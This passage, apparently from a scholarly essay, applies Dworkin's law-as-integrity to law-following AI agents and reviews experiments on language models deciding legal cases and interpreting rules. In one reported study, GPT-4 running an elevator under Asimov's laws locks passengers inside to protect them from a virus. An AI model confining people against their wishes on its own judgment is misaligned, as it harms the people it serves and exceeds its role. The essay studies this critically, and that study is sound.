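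Unjust laws are harder to handle. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system would clearly refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide, but that letting systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. Dworkin's 1975 argument about the fugitive slave laws would sometimes give an agent legal grounds for refusing. But the agent may also find such grounds against a statute that its developer merely dislikes.

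### One reading in every estate

Suppose 100 estates raise the same question as Leo's, and a careful administrator has a 20 percent chance of getting it wrong. A hundred executors working separately would make about 20 mistakes. Their disagreement would show that the question was open, and some of the people who lost would sue. If copies of one agent administered all 100 estates and always gave the same answer, the expected number of mistakes would still be 20. But there would be an 80 percent chance of no mistakes and a 20 percent chance of 100, and there would be no disagreement to alert anyone that the question was open.

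Integrity partly supports using one agent. With separate executors, whether a killer inherits depends on who happens to administer the estate, the kind of arbitrary difference Dworkin condemned in checkerboard statutes. But integrity also requires that the shared principle justify the community's past decisions, so making the same mistake 100 times does not satisfy it.

Correcting the mistake is difficult because most of these decisions would never reach a court. Ruth can sue if the agent pays Leo, but only if she realizes she may have a claim, and by then Leo may have spent the money. If she sues and wins, the developer can change every copy of the agent at once, which is an advantage over executors who may never hear of the ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this would give a single trial judge too much power, since that judge's reading could change how every law-following agent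 behaves. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs such agents.

These problems are a reason to tell an agent to ask or refrain when a hard case would require it to do something difficult to undo. A follower of Dworkin can accept this, because Dworkin's theory concerns what makes it true that Ruth has a right to the estate, and it does not imply that everyone who handles an estate should act on their own answer. If distrust of an interpreter can be a moral reason to use a simpler method, it can also be a reason to send hard cases to a court.

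The agent would still need some of Hercules's ability, because it would have to recognize which cases are hard. Every word in the statute on wills is clear when applied to Leo, so an agent that looked only for ambiguous language would pay him without asking anyone. To see that the case raises a question for a court, the agent would have to notice that paying a murderer conflicts with a principle behind the insurance and fraud decisions.

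## How language models interpret law in experiments

An agent that followed law as integrity would have to find principles that fit past decisions, weigh those principles against each other, and use only the moral considerations that bear on people's rights. Experiments on language models test parts of this process. Most measure whether a model agrees with judges or ordinary people, or whether it gives the same answer twice, because these are easier to check than whether it interpreted the law well.

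### A war crimes appeal

The most direct comparison between a model and human judges uses a test that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed for people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), they gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They wrote briefs that focused on one question of law. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance, and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or counted against it.

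The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's character.

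Spamann and Klöhn gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools and got the opposite result (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). Posner and Saran then gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced (*Judge AI*, 2025).

| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detectable | Strong (rates 45 percent apart) |
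| 91 law students | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

Tech.co's *Study*, a press report, says that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90 percent of cases and the students did so in 85 percent. The judges' 45 percent is a difference between two groups, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

The result for judges is less secure than it appears in the table, because only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges on a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call the effect of law in such experiments "puzzlingly weak", but add that few studies have measured it directly.

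Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist judge. They ask whether following the law more accurately made it a better or worse judge, since most people would agree that the students it resembled were not qualified to be judges. On Dworkin's theory, GPT-4o was not wrong to ignore sympathy. If the defendant's character had no bearing on anyone's rights, Hercules would have ignored it too, and the judges who let it affect their decisions made a mistake.

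But the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o separated relevant moral considerations from irrelevant ones or excluded them all. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes their attempts to change GPT-4o's behavior. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Even when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but the failed prompts don't show that, because further training might have changed it.

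A case like *Riggs* would be a better test. Elmer's crime is a moral fact that does bear on his right to inherit, so a model that excluded all moral considerations would let him inherit. The researchers would have to invent a similar case, since *Riggs* itself is probably in the model's training data.

GPT-4o's tendency to follow precedent is also hard to interpret. A model could follow a precedent because the facts look similar, without identifying the principle that justifies it. And because this precedent was weak, a judge who gave it little force was not necessarily ignoring the law.

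### A rule and a standard

In "Silicon Formalism", Posner and Saran later repeated Klerman and Spamann's car accident experiment, in which a judge has to decide which state's law governs the accident. Some participants had to apply a rule and others a standard. A rule might select the state where the accident happened, while a standard might require the judge to find the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

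Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, but the AI models made no mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, followed the law every time, whether they applied the standard or the rule.

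Applying the standard comes closer to weighing principles than anything in the war crimes appeal, because the judge has to decide how much each connection counts. But Posner and Saran counted any departure from what they took the law to require as an error, though they acknowledged that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may only be using the discretion it gives her. The models' perfect score therefore shows that they can apply a standard where lawyers have a clear view of the result. It is little evidence of how they would decide a case like *McLoughlin*, where the judges disagreed about which considerations should count.

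### Agreement with courts

In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide freedom of assembly cases and what reasons it would give. In the simplest version, a model received only a description of the case. In another, it also received the Court's four-stage method for deciding whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. Other versions retrieved passages from the Court's guide or used a map of how its concepts, questions and precedents are related.

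The newest models did impressively even without retrieved material, but retrieval brought both their outcomes and their reasons substantially closer to the Court's. The test used only 13 cases, which were too recent to be in the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview may have learned the decisions in training. Engel and colleagues point out that a model with perfect recall of the decisions would have predicted them almost perfectly without retrieval.

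This is evidence that models can use legal doctrine to organize an argument, such as one about whether a state had good enough reasons to restrict a protest. It is weaker evidence that they can find the best justification of the case law. Engel and colleagues treated the Court's decisions as the "ground truth" and had a language model compare the predicted reasons with the Court's actual ones. A model that found a better principle than the Court's would therefore score lower. On Dworkin's view a court can be wrong about the law, so scoring models by their agreement with courts cannot detect mistakes that both make.

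The problem is clearer in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing. It uses the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, while accepting that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model tested came closer to this average than the judges did, and the study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. Suppose three judges impose two, four and nine years for the same offense. The average is five, so a model that outputs five years gets a perfect score, even though no judge chose that sentence and the right one may be two.

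### When the wording changes

Kevin Newsom, a federal appellate judge, described in a concurring opinion how he asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He thought models could help show what a word ordinarily means because they learn from a huge range of text, from novels to comment threads. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 138 imaginary insurance claims, using verdicts that an earlier study had collected from more than 1,300 people.

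Fifteen models judged each claim, with the question worded in nine ways. In one version, the models had to say whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and in another the order was "no or yes". In others, they had to say whether he was not covered, whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a model with a settled view should have reached the same verdict each time, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. When the statement given to Llama-70B, a large model, changed from "covered" to "not covered", the share of claims it treated as covered shifted by 44 percentage points.

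This standard is demanding because one of the nine questions asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, wording that confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 claims. Using GPT-4's answers to the plain "yes or no" question, Purushothama and colleagues could predict the majority's verdict 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered".

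GPT-4 still made some striking errors. In one story, a sculptor fills her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's answers strongly favored coverage.

All these models are now out of date, and most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the claim that training on a large amount of text is enough, so the results are better evidence against Newsom's reasoning than against current systems.

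Stability matters for law as integrity because the outcome of a claim should not depend on how someone phrased a question. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party could keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer that party wants. But stability is not enough, since a model that answered "covered" in every case would be perfectly stable. Even if a model always matched the public's understanding of "water", an interpretivist would need a further reason to let that understanding decide the sculptor's claim, such as fairness to people who buy insurance without a lawyer.

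### Ambiguity in a model's own principles

Developers face a similar problem when they train models on written principles. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Earlier passengers had revealed that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that holding them any longer might do more harm than good.

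The law against harm did not specify how to compare infection with imprisonment, so the model had to interpret it. He and his colleagues argue that the same thing happens in Constitutional AI. Some of its principles are very vague, such as one that favors the response "less risky for humanity in the long run". Courts deal with vague texts through precedent, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation, but the training process has no comparable safeguards.

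He and his colleagues tested two remedies for inconsistent interpretation on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. One revises a rule to reduce disagreement about what it requires, much as an agency clarifies a statute. The other instructs the models applying the rule to use a particular method of interpretation. Both made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent.

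For Dworkin, though, disagreement about a principle is not always caused by faulty wording. Suppose a developer starts with the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong, and finds that interpreters disagree about Leo, the heir who committed manslaughter. Rewriting the principle as "no one may inherit from a person he has deliberately killed" would make them agree, and Leo would probably inherit. But the developer would have decided which principle is more just by choosing the clearer text, and the interpreters' agreement would not show that this decision was right.

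The original version of Constitutional AI also differs from the weighing of principles that Dworkin described. He and colleagues explain that the model that criticizes or compares answers uses one randomly selected principle at a time. Training on many examples may produce some balance between the principles, but nobody has to explain why one should prevail in a particular case, the way Earl and Gray each tried to in *Riggs*.

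### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

In his lecture, Posner said that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether these arguments lead to their decisions. Afrouzi makes a stronger objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even if an AI system could predict exactly how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of rationale that a valid judicial decision needs.

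The federal judges' written reasons had the same weakness, since they left out the defendant's character, which seems to have affected the result. This supports Leiter's suggestion that judges may be disingenuous, consciously or not. It does not excuse a model that does the same, because the losing party is entitled to a real justification from either. But an opinion's failure to report what caused the decision is not by itself a sufficient objection to AI judges.

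Researchers can test a model's stated reason for a verdict without looking inside the model. In the example of Ben's broken promise to water Ana's seedlings, suppose a model's verdict favors Ana and its stated reason is that people should pay when others rely on their promises. The researchers could change the story so that Ana never relied on Ben, or replace the twenty decisions enforcing promises with twenty refusals. If the verdict and the stated reason stayed the same, the stated principle would not explain the model's decisions. If the verdict changed when the reliance or the precedents changed, but not when the researchers only reworded the story, that would be better evidence that the model was applying the principle. The researchers would still need a moral argument to decide whether reliance justifies the twenty decisions better than the rival principle about gain.
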